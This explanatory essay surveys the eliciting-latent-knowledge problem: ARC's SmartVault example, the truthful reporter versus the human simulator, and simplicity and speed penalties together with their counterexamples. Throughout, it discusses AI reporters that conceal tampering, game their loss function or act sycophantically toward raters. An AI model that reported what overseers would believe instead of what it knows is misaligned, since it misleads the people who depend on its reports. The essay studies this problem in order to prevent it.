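# Does ordinary training favour AI systems that report what they know over systems that predict what people would believe?

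## What are a truthful reporter and a human simulator, and why might training produce either?

A neural network that learns to predict something, such as the next frame of a video or the next word of a text, also learns a good deal about the world, because events in the world determine what comes next. Researchers in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend) use the term latent knowledge for whatever a network has worked out and uses for its task, whether or not the network ever puts it into words. The obvious way to get that knowledge is to train the network on questions whose answers people can check, and then ask it questions whose answers they can't.

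A network may learn to answer the checkable questions correctly either by reporting what it has worked out or by predicting what a person would believe. These two habits give different answers only where people are wrong or don't know, which is where the answers matter most. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) framed the problem in the way most researchers now discuss it. The report came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of alignment, and its central example is an imaginary vault.

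### The SmartVault

The SmartVault guards a diamond with many sensors and actuators. No person can work the actuators well enough to stop a skilled robber, so an AI system does it. The system's core is the predictor, a model that takes in the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera would record if the system took those actions. People judge whether predicted footage looks good, another model learns to predict their judgments, and the system searches for actions that this second model scores highly.

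Some of the actions that score well protect the diamond. Others replace it with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. These outcomes look the same on film. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them because a capable enough system may find a plan that defeats every sensor. They also consider an ongoing contest between people adding sensors and a machine looking for ways around them dangerous in itself.

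But the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere in its computation, or it could not have predicted what the camera would show once it stopped showing the room. In this sense the predictor "knows" that the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues say they have no formal definition of knowledge. One of their informal signs of it is a feature of the model's computation that correlates reliably with the fact in question, where the correlation is part of the reason the model predicts well.

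Their first proposal is to add a reporter, a second output component that shares the predictor's computation and answers plain-language questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" To train it, they would let a weak AI system run the vault. A weak system might try to tamper with the camera, but so clumsily that anyone could see it. People would then watch the footage and answer the questions, and the reporter would learn from their answers. A person who supplies such labels, or approves or rejects a model's answers, is called a rater.

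### Two reporters with the same score

The reporter might learn to look up the predictor's internal account of events and translate it into the rater's terms. This is a truthful reporter, which ARC calls the direct translator. The reporter might instead learn to use only the predicted footage and the actions to work out what a person would conclude. This is a human simulator.

Christiano's *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches* (2021) has notation that makes the difference exact. Let *s* be a possible course of events as a person conceives of it, let *O(s)* be what the person would observe if *s* happened, and let *ω* be what the person did observe. An idealized person who hears a question *q* first infers how likely each course of events is, given the observations, and then reads an answer off those probabilities:

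HumanAnswer(*q*, *ω*) = Answer(*q*, P(*s* | *O(s)* = *ω*)).

A human simulator computes this quantity. A truthful reporter applies the same function, Answer, to different probabilities, namely the predictor's own, translated into the person's concepts. If the footage shows a diamond and nothing suspicious, the person's probabilities favour a diamond on the pedestal, and the human simulator outputs "yes". The predictor's probabilities favour a theft, and the truthful reporter outputs "no". Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* sets out the same contrast with two worlds that look identical on camera. With an obvious theft added, the cases are these:

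| What happens | What the camera shows | Truthful reporter: "Is the diamond still there?" | Human simulator: "Is the diamond still there?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on its pedestal | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it after rigging the camera | A diamond | No | Yes |

Training contains only cases like those in the top two rows, since people can't label the bottom one reliably. Suppose the raters label 10,000 such clips and get every one right, and suppose a reporter incurs a penalty of 1 for each answer that departs from the label and 0 otherwise. The human simulator incurs nothing, because the labels are what people concluded and it outputs what people conclude. The truthful reporter also incurs nothing, because the labels are true and the predictor, in clips this simple, has the facts right as well. The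 two have the same total, 0, and no further clips of the same sort will separate them. (If a rater does slip, the human simulator copies the slip and scores slightly better.)

A truthful reporter can still be wrong about the world, because it passes on what the predictor has worked out, and the predictor may be mistaken. Some other work uses "honest" for a system that reports what it has worked out, and keeps "truthful" for agreement with the facts. *A benchmark for measuring honesty in AI systems*, which introduced the MASK test, makes this distinction and reports that language models do not necessarily become more honest as they get larger.

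An answer can be false even if people with the same evidence would give it. Christiano gave an example in a discussion reproduced in *A problem and three ideas*. An intruder gets into a datacenter, takes control of the drives that hold the surveillance logs and erases every trace of the visit. A model reports that no one entered, and a person with only the logs would say the same. The answer is wrong, and imitating people is one way a model can come to give it. Christiano was responding to a reader of his early posts who doubted that there is a fact of the matter about whether a model is a truthful reporter or a human simulator, since people set up the exercise and any "real" answer is therefore a human answer. He conceded that nobody has a precise general definition of answering honestly, but the example doesn't need one. The reader replied that ordinary words are still ambiguous, since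 "no one" may mean "no one without permission". Because of this ambiguity, Christiano and colleagues consider only plain questions with unambiguous answers.

### What decides between them

Training procedures favour some solutions over others quite consistently, even when the solutions fit the data equally well. This tendency is their inductive bias. It comes from the design of the network, its starting weights, the method that adjusts the weights, and any extra penalty on complicated solutions (regularization). Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, an account for lay readers, is therefore a little too pessimistic when it says that a system with error-free training answers may as well flip a coin to choose between the truth and whatever the questioner believes is true.

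In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues give a deliberately silly example of two rules that fit the same data. One rule answers every question correctly. The other answers correctly unless the year is 2022, when it outputs "banana". The two rules agree on all data from 2021 and differ only once 2022 begins. Christiano and colleagues set the banana rule aside because they think realistic regularization would exclude it, since it is the correct rule with a pointless exception added.

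The human simulator is a coherent rule, and even a fairly literal description of where the labels came from, since people produced them by watching footage and drawing conclusions. The truthful reporter makes sense too, because the predictor has to build up an understanding of the situation anyway, and the most natural way to answer a question may be to translate that understanding into words. Christiano and colleagues call this plausible on its face. Since both rules are sensible, general confidence that networks avoid absurd rules doesn't settle which one training will produce.

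The problem arises even for small reporters. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a model's internal activations (the numbers its units produce as it processes an input), with weights chosen to predict a property such as whether a statement is true. Suppose that one unit in the SmartVault's predictor tracks whether the diamond is in the room, and another tracks whether a person watching would think so. On the training clips the two rise and fall together, so a probe trained on the raters' labels could put its weight on either. Christiano and colleagues suggest that researchers who inspect networks by hand could also pick the wrong unit, though in easy cases its relations to other units might reveal the mistake.

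Much also depends on the concepts the predictor uses. In this literature, an ontology is the set of concepts a model or person uses to describe the world. A person may think of the diamond as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country", while the predictor records what occupies each point in space. This is a mild ontology mismatch, because a short procedure can translate the predictor's description into the person's by finding the diamond among the points and checking which of the person's categories its location falls under. Other mismatches could be far messier, and a truthful reporter would then need a long and complex translation procedure, perhaps more complex than a model of a person.

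The human simulator may not have to build its own model of a person. A predictor that forecasts a world with people in it already has to forecast people, and the simulator can reuse that computation. Christiano's *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly* (2021) treats this reuse, called weight sharing, as one of two main reasons training might go wrong, the other being mistakes in the labels.

### The naive training strategy

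Christiano had described the general approach earlier in 2021, before the SmartVault, and called it the naive training strategy. Developers train a model jointly on some task, such as making money, and on answering a wide range of questions about the world. They train it on questions that people can answer reliably, using those people's answers as data, and hope that its answers to all other questions also draw on everything it uses for the task. If the model buys a stock because it expects a merger, its answers should mention the merger. If it expects the merger because it inferred that executives of the two companies have been in talks for a month, its answers should mention the talks. Christiano wanted the model to report the facts about the world on which its trading depends, not its reasons for buying.

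He called the hoped-for result the intended policy, which is to answer questions honestly and to the best of the model's ability. He called the alternative the instrumental policy, or "game the loss function" for short. The loss function is the formula that turns a model's answers into a penalty. Under the instrumental policy, the model gives good answers only because they receive a low penalty, and it gives bad answers wherever they would receive an equally low one.

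Simulating the labeler is one way to game the loss function, and it works when the penalty measures departure from a person's answer. If developers change the penalty, the gaming changes too. Christiano and colleagues consider a more forgiving penalty, which applies only when an answer is unambiguously worse than some alternative. A model could keep that penalty low with any answer that the judge can't clearly fault, including answers that neither the rater nor the predictor would endorse. They also consider a richer source of labels, in which a person operates the vault, tampers with it in ways that other people would miss, and labels the footage from inside knowledge. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer now fails in training. But a reporter still passes if it applies human concepts more thoroughly than any actual person and checks for every trick that a human operator could devise.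 It simulates no particular labeler, yet it conceals the theft when the AI system uses a trick that depends on physics no human understands. Checking answers for consistency across many situations has a similar problem, because a model can learn to give whatever answers look consistent to the people who do the checking.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned this into a rule of thumb when it offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for solutions. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* required entrants to consider the case in which "you get what you train for", where a model chooses its outputs to minimize whatever penalty they proposed.

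A model can learn to predict its rater without plotting against anyone. Christiano's *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* describes the instrumental policy as telling people what they want to hear, and argues that simple forms of it will probably appear well before deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training as part of a longer plan.

### Who expects what

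Christiano reported in 2021 that he had spent seven years discussing alignment with machine-learning researchers, and that a large fraction of the optimists among them expected to find some strategy that gets smart enough models to generalize in the intended way. This is slightly weaker than believing that ordinary training suffices, because the strategy could include extra techniques. Christiano and colleagues later described two groups of optimists. One thinks the problem will turn out to be easy even for arbitrarily capable systems, perhaps because the naive strategy simply works. The other accepts that it will be a problem for superintelligent systems, but thinks people can get by with weaker systems, whose work they can break into pieces small enough to check, and use them to reach a safer position.

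A commenter on *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* distinguished optimism about generalization from optimism about scalable oversight (methods by which AI helps people judge work they could not judge alone). The commenter held only the second kind and suspected that many machine-learning researchers do too, so Christiano's impression of a broad consensus may overstate how many people count on generalization. Christiano replied that generalization is more plausible for reports than for decisions, because translating a model's picture of the world into a person's is one uniform task, while making good decisions is not.

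The doubters' views vary as well. Christiano described many alignment researchers as very sceptical of the whole project. He disagreed with them mostly about method, because he wanted to find the simplest hard case before concluding that the problem is hard. Eliezer Yudkowsky seemed to Christiano and colleagues tentatively hopeful about contemporary machine learning but not about sufficiently powerful systems, because he expects the best available predictor of the labels always to model the person who gave them. Christiano himself thought the instrumental policy would eventually be a severe problem, but did not expect it in systems like GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. He proposed training a language model on some kinds of question about French sentences and checking whether it answers another kind honestly. He gave a strong positive result about even odds. The commenter put more than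 80% on a negative result, while noting that much depends on what counts as one. Both figures are off-the-cuff guesses from people who had not run the experiment.

In its report, ARC looks for a training method that works in the worst case, whatever the predictor's inner workings, so it rejects a method if it can conceive of a single counterexample. The SmartVault example shows that the naive strategy can fail, but not how often it fails with the networks people actually train. When ARC announced the prizes, it said that such situations may or may not come up in practice.

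Three arguments suggest that ordinary training may not often fail to produce a truthful reporter. Modeling a person and rerunning that person's reasoning looks like more work than reading off what the predictor has already computed, so a bias towards simple or fast solutions might favour truthful reporting. Language models also appear to represent truth linearly, with true and false statements separating along a direction in activation space (a truth direction), which would make the honest answer easy for a reporter to extract. Finally, models fine-tuned to answer falsely seem to keep much of the correct information internally, which suggests that knowledge survives even when training discourages stating it.

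There is an objection to each of these. Translating between the model's concepts and people's may be complicated where the two differ, and weight sharing may let the model represent a person with little added complexity. A direction in the model's activations that seems to represent truth may instead track what people say or believe. Even if a model retains knowledge, ordinary training may not lead the model to report it. Other objections concern the training signal. Raters make mistakes, and each mistake rewards a model that predicts raters' judgments. Raters also approve of answers they like, which can teach sycophancy, the habit of telling listeners what they want to hear rather than what is accurate. Language models also learn from text that contains popular errors, which they may repeat as imitative falsehoods.

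Current models already show some of this behaviour. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in 2026 that models change their answers to please users and contradict facts that they state correctly under neutral prompts. Its researchers designed the settings to elicit such behaviour, so their collection of roughly 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families is weak evidence of how common it is in ordinary use.

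## Is it simpler to translate the model's knowledge or to model a person?

Two reporters that fit the raters' labels equally well may differ in length. A reporter's description length is the number of bits it takes to write the reporter down, given that the predictor already exists. A training procedure with a bias towards simple solutions works roughly as if each extra bit halved a solution's initial odds. A reporter that is 100 bits longer than its rival therefore starts with odds 2^100 times lower, and labels that fit both equally well don't change that ratio. Networks don't literally count bits, but developers get a similar bias from weight decay, which penalizes large weights, and from early stopping, which ends training before a network reaches its most intricate fit. Christiano and colleagues don't commit to a particular penalty on complexity, because they expect the same counterexample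 to defeat essentially all of them.

### What each reporter has to contain

To compare the lengths, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the person both reason with a Bayes net, a web of variables in which arrows show which variables depend on which. One variable might be whether the diamond is in the room, and another the voltage on a wire. Real predictors are messier, but a worst-case method has to work on tidy ones too.

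A human simulator has to contain the person's entire net, a procedure for drawing inferences in it, and a way of extracting the predicted footage from the predictor. Part of the net won't do, even for a question about one diamond, since a person who watches the footage judges where the diamond is partly from beliefs about cameras, doors and robbers. A truthful reporter needs one function for each human concept, which computes the person's variable from the predictor's variables. It can leave out how the concepts bear on one another, because the predictor has already worked out what happened. With L for length in bits:

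L(human simulator) = L(person's net) + L(inference) + L(extracting the footage)

L(truthful reporter) = L(concept 1) + L(concept 2) + … + L(concept *n*)

By this measure, the truthful reporter should be shorter. Developers could widen the gap by training a separate reporter for a narrow class of questions, such as where diamonds are. The truthful reporter would then need to translate only a few concepts, while the human simulator would be as long as before. Even a reporter for a single question would be useful, since developers who trusted it could train a general reporter to agree with it.

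### What happens as the predictor grows

The human simulator's length depends on the person's net and hardly at all on the predictor, whereas each of the truthful reporter's functions starts from the predictor's variables, so its length depends on how the predictor represents the world. Suppose a rater asks how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents solid objects, the function has to pick out the ones that are people. If the predictor represents molecules, the function also has to specify which arrangements of molecules make up a person, and if it represents atoms or fields, the function needs further layers of definition. Christiano and colleagues see no obvious upper limit to this growth. Once the predictor is large enough, the truthful reporter is longer than the human simulator, so a penalty on complexity selects the human simulator, even when the question is narrow.

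They grant that the example isn't realistic, and that it can't go on for ever because the physical world has only finite complexity. They think a predictor that reasons from fundamental physics is unlikely, and that its translation would be comparatively easy to find. A predictor might also use higher-level ideas that people lack. For instance, it might forecast a society from principles about how ideas spread, with no variable for what any individual believes.

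Christiano and colleagues worry most about predictors whose workings don't sort into recognizable abstractions. They had little evidence for this worry in 2021. Researchers who looked inside language models had recognized some structures but failed to recognize many others, and Christiano and colleagues accept that the rest may be familiar concepts nobody has identified yet. They also admit that they can't say precisely what the translating functions should do, or why such functions should exist in general.

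### Cells and gliders

They do work through one case in which the right translation is clear. It takes place in John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are, and every other cell is dead at the next step. Stable and moving patterns arise from these rules. The best known is the glider, which has five live cells and creeps diagonally across the grid. (An earlier write-up, *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, came out of a week's work with Christiano on the same hard case, and ARC's report replaced it.)

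The predictor in this universe knows the rules. Its internal state is a probability distribution over complete histories of the grid, and it discards every history that conflicts with the observations. The people see only how many cells are alive in each 1,000 by 1,000 block, and they have worked out a physics of objects that explains these counts. An object they call D has size 5 and moves diagonally. E has size 13 and moves along rows or columns, and A has size 4 and stays put. They label patches they can't explain Active or Stable, and they know that an Active patch turns Stable on 10% of steps and emits a D on 2%. D is the glider, which they know only as a difference of five that moves through the counts.

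A rater asks how likely it is that a D is at a certain place at a certain time. The truthful reporter contains a dictionary that gives the cell pattern for each object. It looks up the pattern for D and adds up the probabilities of the predictor's histories in which that pattern appears at that place and time. The human simulator has no dictionary. For each history, it computes the block counts, works out which objects a person would infer from them, and adds up the probability that the person would give to a D. If an unfamiliar cluster of cells changes the counts exactly as a glider would, the truthful reporter answers that there is no D there, while the human simulator answers that there probably is one.

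The remaining parts of both reporters are short, so the comparison comes down to the dictionary against the people's physics. The dictionary is much shorter if objects are small. A glider fits in a box of 3 by 3 cells, so nine bits fix its shape. But if the objects people call D were ships that filled a box of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, writing out an arbitrary shape in that box would take a million bits. In the people's physics, only the figure for the object's size would have to change, and a number up to a million takes 20 bits. These figures are only illustrative, but they follow the growth rates that Christiano and colleagues give, in which the dictionary grows in proportion to the number of cells in an object and the people's physics grows more slowly.

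The figure of a million bits applies only if the shape is arbitrary. A shape that keeps moving isn't arbitrary, because most arrangements of cells fall apart or settle down. A description such as "the smallest shape that moves along a row at this speed" might identify it in a few dozen bits, although finding the shape from that description could take an enormous search.

Christiano and colleagues have a similar idea for diamonds. If a predictor models the world as quarks, its reporter could identify diamonds without storing a definition of them in terms of quarks. It could store a few facts, such as that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly and occur in the earth's mantle, and look for a function of the quarks that satisfies them. A few facts may be enough to identify diamonds, whereas a human simulator has to include everything a person knows about them. But a function that picks out whatever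 a person would take to be a diamond can satisfy the same facts in every case people can check. The short description therefore has to rule out the human simulator, and it isn't clear that any short description does.

The dictionary's length might also be offset, because a working dictionary contains a lot of information about its predictor. For example, a dictionary that treats a diamond as present whenever the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal works for that predictor but gives gibberish for most others. A suitable penalty could count this shared information once instead of twice. The predictor and truthful reporter together might then have a shorter description than the predictor and human simulator together. To bring this about, Christiano and colleagues considered penalizing reporters that work with many different predictors. A human simulator does, since it needs nothing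 from the predictor except the footage.

Their counterexample is a human simulator that memorizes its own predictor and answers nonsensically when paired with a different one. Memorizing the predictor adds a lot of complexity if it is a long list of separate facts, but almost none if it is something like the Game of Life, which has a vast number of cells and only three rules. A predictor of the real world can't be that short, because it also has to contain facts about how things start out, including what people are like. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this favours the truthful reporter, since the human simulator accounts for the part of the predictor that describes people just as well.

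### When the predictor already models people

So far the human simulator has needed its own model of a person, but with weight sharing it could use the predictor's. Christiano's 2021 post on weight sharing describes a model that gets a few days of video and answers questions about what will happen next, such as whether Alice will take the train home. A truthful reporter needs rules that connect the predictor's concepts with words in a natural language, and Christiano thought that the meanings of words contain a lot of information that can't be expressed more briefly. A human simulator only needs to find the part of the predictor's world model that represents what the labelers will write down.

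In his illustrative numbers, the model of the world takes *N* bits, where *N* is about a trillion. The translation rules take 10,000 bits and the pointer to the labelers takes 1,000. The truthful model therefore takes *N* + 10,000 bits and the human simulator takes *N* + 1,000. Because both totals include *N*, the human simulator is 9,000 bits simpler however large the model of the world is.

Christiano thought the truthful model specifies how people use words twice, first implicitly in its model of people and then in its translation rules. He proposed that training specify the rules first and infer part of the model of people from them. The network would have two output components, one for the true answer and one for the answer a person would give. In the first stage, training fixes both components and half of the model of the world, excluding everything about how people answer questions.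 This takes *N*/2 + 11,000 bits. In the second stage, training fills in the rest under the condition that the two components agree on a set of questions with reliable answers.

The condition saves bits because hardly any of the possible ways to fill in the people would make them use words correctly. If only one in 2^10,000 does, the condition replaces 10,000 bits of description, and the second stage takes *N*/2 − 10,000 bits. The total is *N* + 1,000, the same as for the human simulator. Christiano expected the method to recover at most the bits it used on the truthful component, so a tie would be its best result.

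He hoped to break the tie with two sets of labels. One comes from a quick process, in which a person answers the questions unaided. The other comes from a careful process, in which people use more recordings, more witnesses and help from other AI systems, and catch some of the quick process's errors. The agreement condition covers only questions that the quick process gets right. The component that gives the network's answers must also fit some questions that only the careful process gets right, so it can't be a simulator of the quick process. It could be a simulator of the careful process, but Christiano supposed that this would take 2,000 bits, so a network that uses it for both components takes *N* + 2,000 bits. A network with a truthful answering component, whose other component predicts the quick labels, still takes *N* + 1,000 bits, so it is simpler.

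Christiano called this set of assumptions somewhat heroic and thought the details were unlikely to hold up. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a follow-up by a collaborator on the idea, identifies numerous problems with the proposal and patches some of them. The proposal's lasting contribution is the observation that the truthful reporter's extra length is partly redundant. A training method that exploited this redundancy could remove the human simulator's advantage, but ordinary training has no step that does so.

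By the end of 2021, Christiano and colleagues had stopped focusing on the case where the reporter shares weights with the predictor. They reasoned that a reporter prevented from reusing the predictor's model of people could still build its own, and that building one can still be simpler than translating the predictor's knowledge. Preventing the reporter from building its own model requires a method that relies on something other than simplicity. In most other respects, a reporter that builds its own model behaves much like one that reuses the predictor's. They also preferred the case without weight sharing because it needs fewer assumptions and applies to predictors in any domain, including ones that contain no people.

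These are good reasons if the goal is a method that never fails, but they have no bearing on how often weight sharing occurs. A language model learns from text that people wrote, and it can't predict such text well without representing what writers believe and how they answer questions. For these models, reusing that representation is the more likely route to a human simulator. It adds little complexity at any size of predictor, whereas the Game of Life argument matters only once translation has become long.

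### Keeping people out of the model

Developers might therefore try to train systems that contain no model of a person for the reporter to use. A post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment research group, argued for more safety work that avoids human models, though it acknowledged that this seems difficult. The post distinguishes what people want on reflection from how they evaluate it, such as by approving of what looks good on limited information. A human simulator needs to model only how people evaluate.

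In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, Christiano agreed that a system with no information about people couldn't reuse a model of them. But he thought some information would always leak. A system that observes things people have made can infer what concepts they find natural and how they reason. It may become something between a truthful reporter and a human simulator, using whatever it has picked up. Christiano thought moderate leakage might be harmless, though it would make him quite uncomfortable. He also objected to any safety method that depends on hiding a fixed set of facts from an increasingly capable system, and compared it to "security through obscurity", the practice of protecting a computer system by concealing how it works.

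Testing whether the hiding had succeeded would also be awkward. One design from the discussion trains a second model, an adversary, to extract facts about people from the first model's internal states, and trains the first model to prevent this. The result is informative only if the adversary doesn't already know the facts. With a lot of training, the adversary may learn about people on its own, but with little training it may miss facts that the first model has only made hard to read. Christiano set the whole approach aside, though he noted that it breaks his particular arguments for why the problem is hard and said he might return to it if everything else failed. It was never practical for a model trained on the writing of millions of people.

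### Other reporters that fit the labels

Hiding people also does not rule out a reporter that never represents a person's psychology, a case Christiano describes in *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches*. The reporter has to translate the predictor's states into states in a person's picture of the world. The truthful way is to use a correspondence between them, which might group parts into objects or sort plants into the categories people use. It may be simpler to take the footage the model predicts and find the state in the person's picture that would produce it.

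The method that goes through the footage produces a human simulator. It requires only the person's picture of the world, which training on questions and answers reveals anyway, so it is shorter if that picture takes fewer bits to describe than the correspondence between it and the predictor's picture. Christiano thought the person's picture could well take fewer bits. People arrive at it by something like a search for simple accounts that predict well, so a bias towards simplicity finds it easily, and he saw no comparable reason why the correspondence should be short. He also said that the whole argument felt shaky and that he wanted to check it on worked examples. The correspondence may turn out to be simple, or it may save as many bits as it uses, because it largely determines the person's picture once the predictor's is given.

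He suggested having AI assistants design elaborate observations. This would make the footage route longer, since a reporter that goes through the observations has to specify how they arise. He expected only a modest, constant advantage from this, unless the sensors became so good that nobody could fool them.

A different reporter honestly translates the starting situation into human concepts, then deduces the rest from those concepts alone. Suppose the predictor tracks bacteria and the person has no concept of them. The translation records that Alice is "sick", and as the person understands it, sickness is unpredictable. Asked whether she will recover, this reporter gives the person's vague odds, although the predictor knows the outcome. On checkable questions about short, familiar events, this reporter would do as well as a truthful one. In Christiano's more worrying example, an AI system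 builds tiny machines that could easily overpower people, but a reporter that translates only the starting situation would make people appear to be in control. He came to think, tentatively, that such losses in translation are tolerable, because machines that people can't conceive of do harm only through effects that people can conceive of. That argument requires the reporter to translate later events too, as a truthful reporter does.

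A reporter could also use a wrong dictionary that happens to fit the labels. Suppose raters label 20 clips, about half of them "yes". An unrelated yes-or-no feature of the predictor has about a one in a million chance of matching all 20 labels, so among a billion such features or combinations of features, roughly a thousand would match by luck. Labelling 100 clips would be enough to rule out these accidental matches. But more labels wouldn't rule out a feature that matches them for a reason, such as one that represents what a person watching the clip would think.

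They also do not remove a reporter that makes up its dictionary to suit each answer. The logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic has some interpretation that makes all of them true, and later proofs of this completeness theorem show how to construct one. A reporter could in principle work out what a rater would say and then find a reading of the predictor's activations under which the statement holds. Christiano and colleagues make the related point that where human concepts correspond only to very complicated functions of a network's activations, a reporter can easily make up the structure that people inspecting the network are looking for. A bias towards simplicity gives some protection, because a reporter that predicts the rater and then constructs a dictionary is longer than a plain human simulator, which predicts the rater and answers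 directly. The simulator should therefore displace it.

Penalties that target the human simulator's behaviour seem to lead to small additions to the simulator rather than to truthful reporting. Some entrants for the Alignment Research Center's prizes suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, because a human simulator gives the same answer for any two situations that look alike on camera. But a simulator can vary its answers by treating the predictor's internal state as a random number and using it to choose among the explanations that fit the footage. If the simulator was already much shorter than the truthful reporter, it is still shorter after this addition.

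### When the simplicity argument holds

Which is simpler depends on how long a description the translator and the human simulator each need, given the predictor. Christiano and colleagues reason about these lengths theoretically and don't measure them in any network. The case for translation looks strongest for a specialized predictor that represents ordinary objects and doesn't have to forecast people. The SmartVault's predictor would be an example if it tracked doors, diamonds and robbers as solid bodies. Translation would then take only short functions, while a human simulator would have to build a whole picture of the world from the labels. If the predictor's concepts are very different from ours, the truthful reporter loses this advantage, even though the human simulator still has no model of a person to reuse.

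Training on human text makes both reporters simpler. The model learns people's concepts along with their words, which should simplify translation, and it learns their beliefs and manner of answering, which simplifies simulation. Suppose "this is true" and "a person would say this is true" both correspond to directions in the model's activations, and a linear probe reads a layer of 4,096 numbers. A probe for either property has 4,096 weights, so a penalty on complexity favours neither unless one needs noticeably larger weights. The simplicity argument then gives no reason to expect either a human simulator or a truthful reporter from a language model.

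Results from current models may not hold for larger ones. In what they call a caricature, Christiano and colleagues suggest that a method that works on tidy predictors with up to 10^9 parameters might keep working on real, messy networks with up to 10^12, because most of a real network's parameters don't belong to one unified model of the world. If they are right, translating the model's knowledge becomes more complex than simulating a person only at a larger size than the tidy case suggests. Honest answers from models below that size would then be weak evidence about models above it.

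## Is it cheaper to read off the truth or to compute what a person would conclude?

Even where the human simulator is the shorter reporter, it may be the slower one, because a short rule can take a long time to run. To answer one question about the diamond, a human simulator has to work out what a person would infer from the whole clip. The predictor has already worked out what happened, so a truthful reporter may only need to look up the result. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider a penalty on the time a reporter takes. In their sketch of the algorithm, training minimizes

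(penalty for wrong answers) + λ × (time the reporter takes to answer),

where λ sets the strength of the second term and is 0.1 in their example. Both reporters match the labels, so the second term decides between them.

### How long a lookup takes

Looking up the truth can be slow, because in a predictor with 10^13 variables the answer to a question may depend on a great many of them. In the Game of Life example, a truthful reporter has to compare every cell of an object's pattern with the grid, so its work grows in proportion to the number of cells. Christiano and colleagues assume that people see coarser counts when objects are larger, so the work of inferring objects from the counts grows more slowly. A simulator that copies a person's reasoning step by step does the same amount of work however large the predictor becomes, so past some size it is faster than the truthful reporter.

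But copying an observer's reasoning fails when the labels come from someone who knows more than the observer. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. An operator thinks of three and exploits one of them. An observer thinks of three others, finds no sign that anyone used them, and concludes that nobody touched the camera. A simulator of the observer copies this mistake. An improved human simulator, which applies the same concepts more thoroughly, checks all hundred weaknesses and gives the operator's answer.

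The improved simulator answers more accurately but needs more computation. Inferring causes from footage can take an enormous amount of computation, and in some cases, such as recovering a message from its encrypted form, no feasible amount is enough. A truthful reporter can reuse inference the predictor has already done, and a larger predictor gives it more to reuse. The reporter's advantage in speed could therefore last as predictors grow, whereas its advantage in simplicity runs out.

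This works only if the training questions are hard enough. If checking a hundred weaknesses is enough for a perfect score, the improved simulator also needs only a fixed amount of computation, and translation is again slower when the predictor is large enough. A useful question has to be hard to answer from the footage but easy for the predictor, and someone has to know the answer in order to label it. These requirements are hard to meet together. For example, an operator who types a message and encrypts it knows what it said, but the predictor can't recover it, so neither reporter can answer a question about it. Translation also has to save more time than any other change to the simulator would.

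Christiano and colleagues nonetheless found this counterexample more hopeful than their earlier ones, and they couldn't rule out that a well-chosen set of questions would make translation clearly faster than the alternatives. They thought a weaker result might also be enough, because if the fastest reporter contained a translator among its shortcuts, people might find a way to extract it. They put the chance of improving their penalties enough to achieve this below 50%.

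A strong penalty on computation time can favour a reporter that memorizes its training data. If trained on 10,000 clips, it could recognize each one from a few distinguishing numbers and return a stored label, which takes very little computation but is useless on a new clip. To prevent this, developers have to penalize complexity as well as time, which again puts the truthful reporter at a disadvantage because of its length.

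### The robber who tampers first

Events in the vault happen before they show up in the footage, so a predictor that works through events in order represents a theft before it represents the footage. Suppose a robber takes the diamond behind a fake screen, and the screen rips after the robber has gone. A truthful reporter can report that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft. A human simulator has to wait until the predictor has worked out whether the screen will rip on camera.

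Developers could use the difference by penalising a reporter for all the computation needed to produce the activations it reads. The penalty would also have to cover the reporter's own computation, since otherwise it could read only the predictor's inputs and redo the rest itself. In a crude version, developers would attach an answering component to every layer of the network and favour the ones that branch off early.

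The counterexample is a robber who rigs the camera first and steals the diamond later. Suppose the clip lasts ten minutes and the predictor spends one unit of computation on each minute. The robber rigs the camera flawlessly at minute 2, and will steal the diamond at minute 7 only if nobody can detect it. A truthful reporter needs 7 units to learn whether the diamond has gone, and a simulator that waits for the complete footage needs 10. But once the camera is rigged at minute 2, a person will see a diamond whatever happens next. A reporter that stops as soon as it finds a reason to think *either* that the diamond will stay *or* that the person will believe so can answer "yes" after 2 units, plus the computation needed to find that reason. Its answer is wrong, because the robber takes the diamond at minute 7.

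Training can favour this shortcut if it ever saves time on the labelled clips. If a robber rigs the camera, finds the pedestal locked and goes home, the raters correctly say the diamond is there. The shortcut reaches the same answer five simulated minutes before a reporter that waits to see what the robber does. Christiano and colleagues add that when each further variable takes the predictor a lot of computation, even a small chance of stopping early justifies a long search for a reason to stop. So the truthful reporter may be faster than a simulator that reads the finished footage, but slower than one that predicts the person's belief from earlier events.

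### Specificity and consistency

Developers could also penalize something other than a reporter's own length or speed. One such penalty, which the simplicity argument already raised, falls on reporters that work with many different predictors. To measure this, Christiano and colleagues would search for the simplest predictor with which a given reporter still gives plausible answers. The penalty is then

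length(reporter) + length(actual predictor) − length(simplest predictor that works with the reporter).

Some invented figures, in thousands of bits, illustrate the penalty. The actual predictor takes 1,000. A truthful reporter takes 300 and works only with predictors of at least 800, so its penalty is 300 + 1,000 − 800 = 500. A human simulator takes 100 but works with a predictor of 200, so its penalty is 100 + 1,000 − 200 = 900. The simulator that memorizes its predictor takes 1,100 and has a penalty of 1,100. The truthful reporter therefore has the lowest penalty.

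If the actual predictor instead takes 10, as one built on a few physical laws might, the truthful reporter still needs its dictionary of 300, and the third term can reduce its penalty by at most 10. The memorizing simulator's penalty is only 110. Adding a penalty on time hardly helps, because this simulator can make one random spot check of the predictor before each answer.

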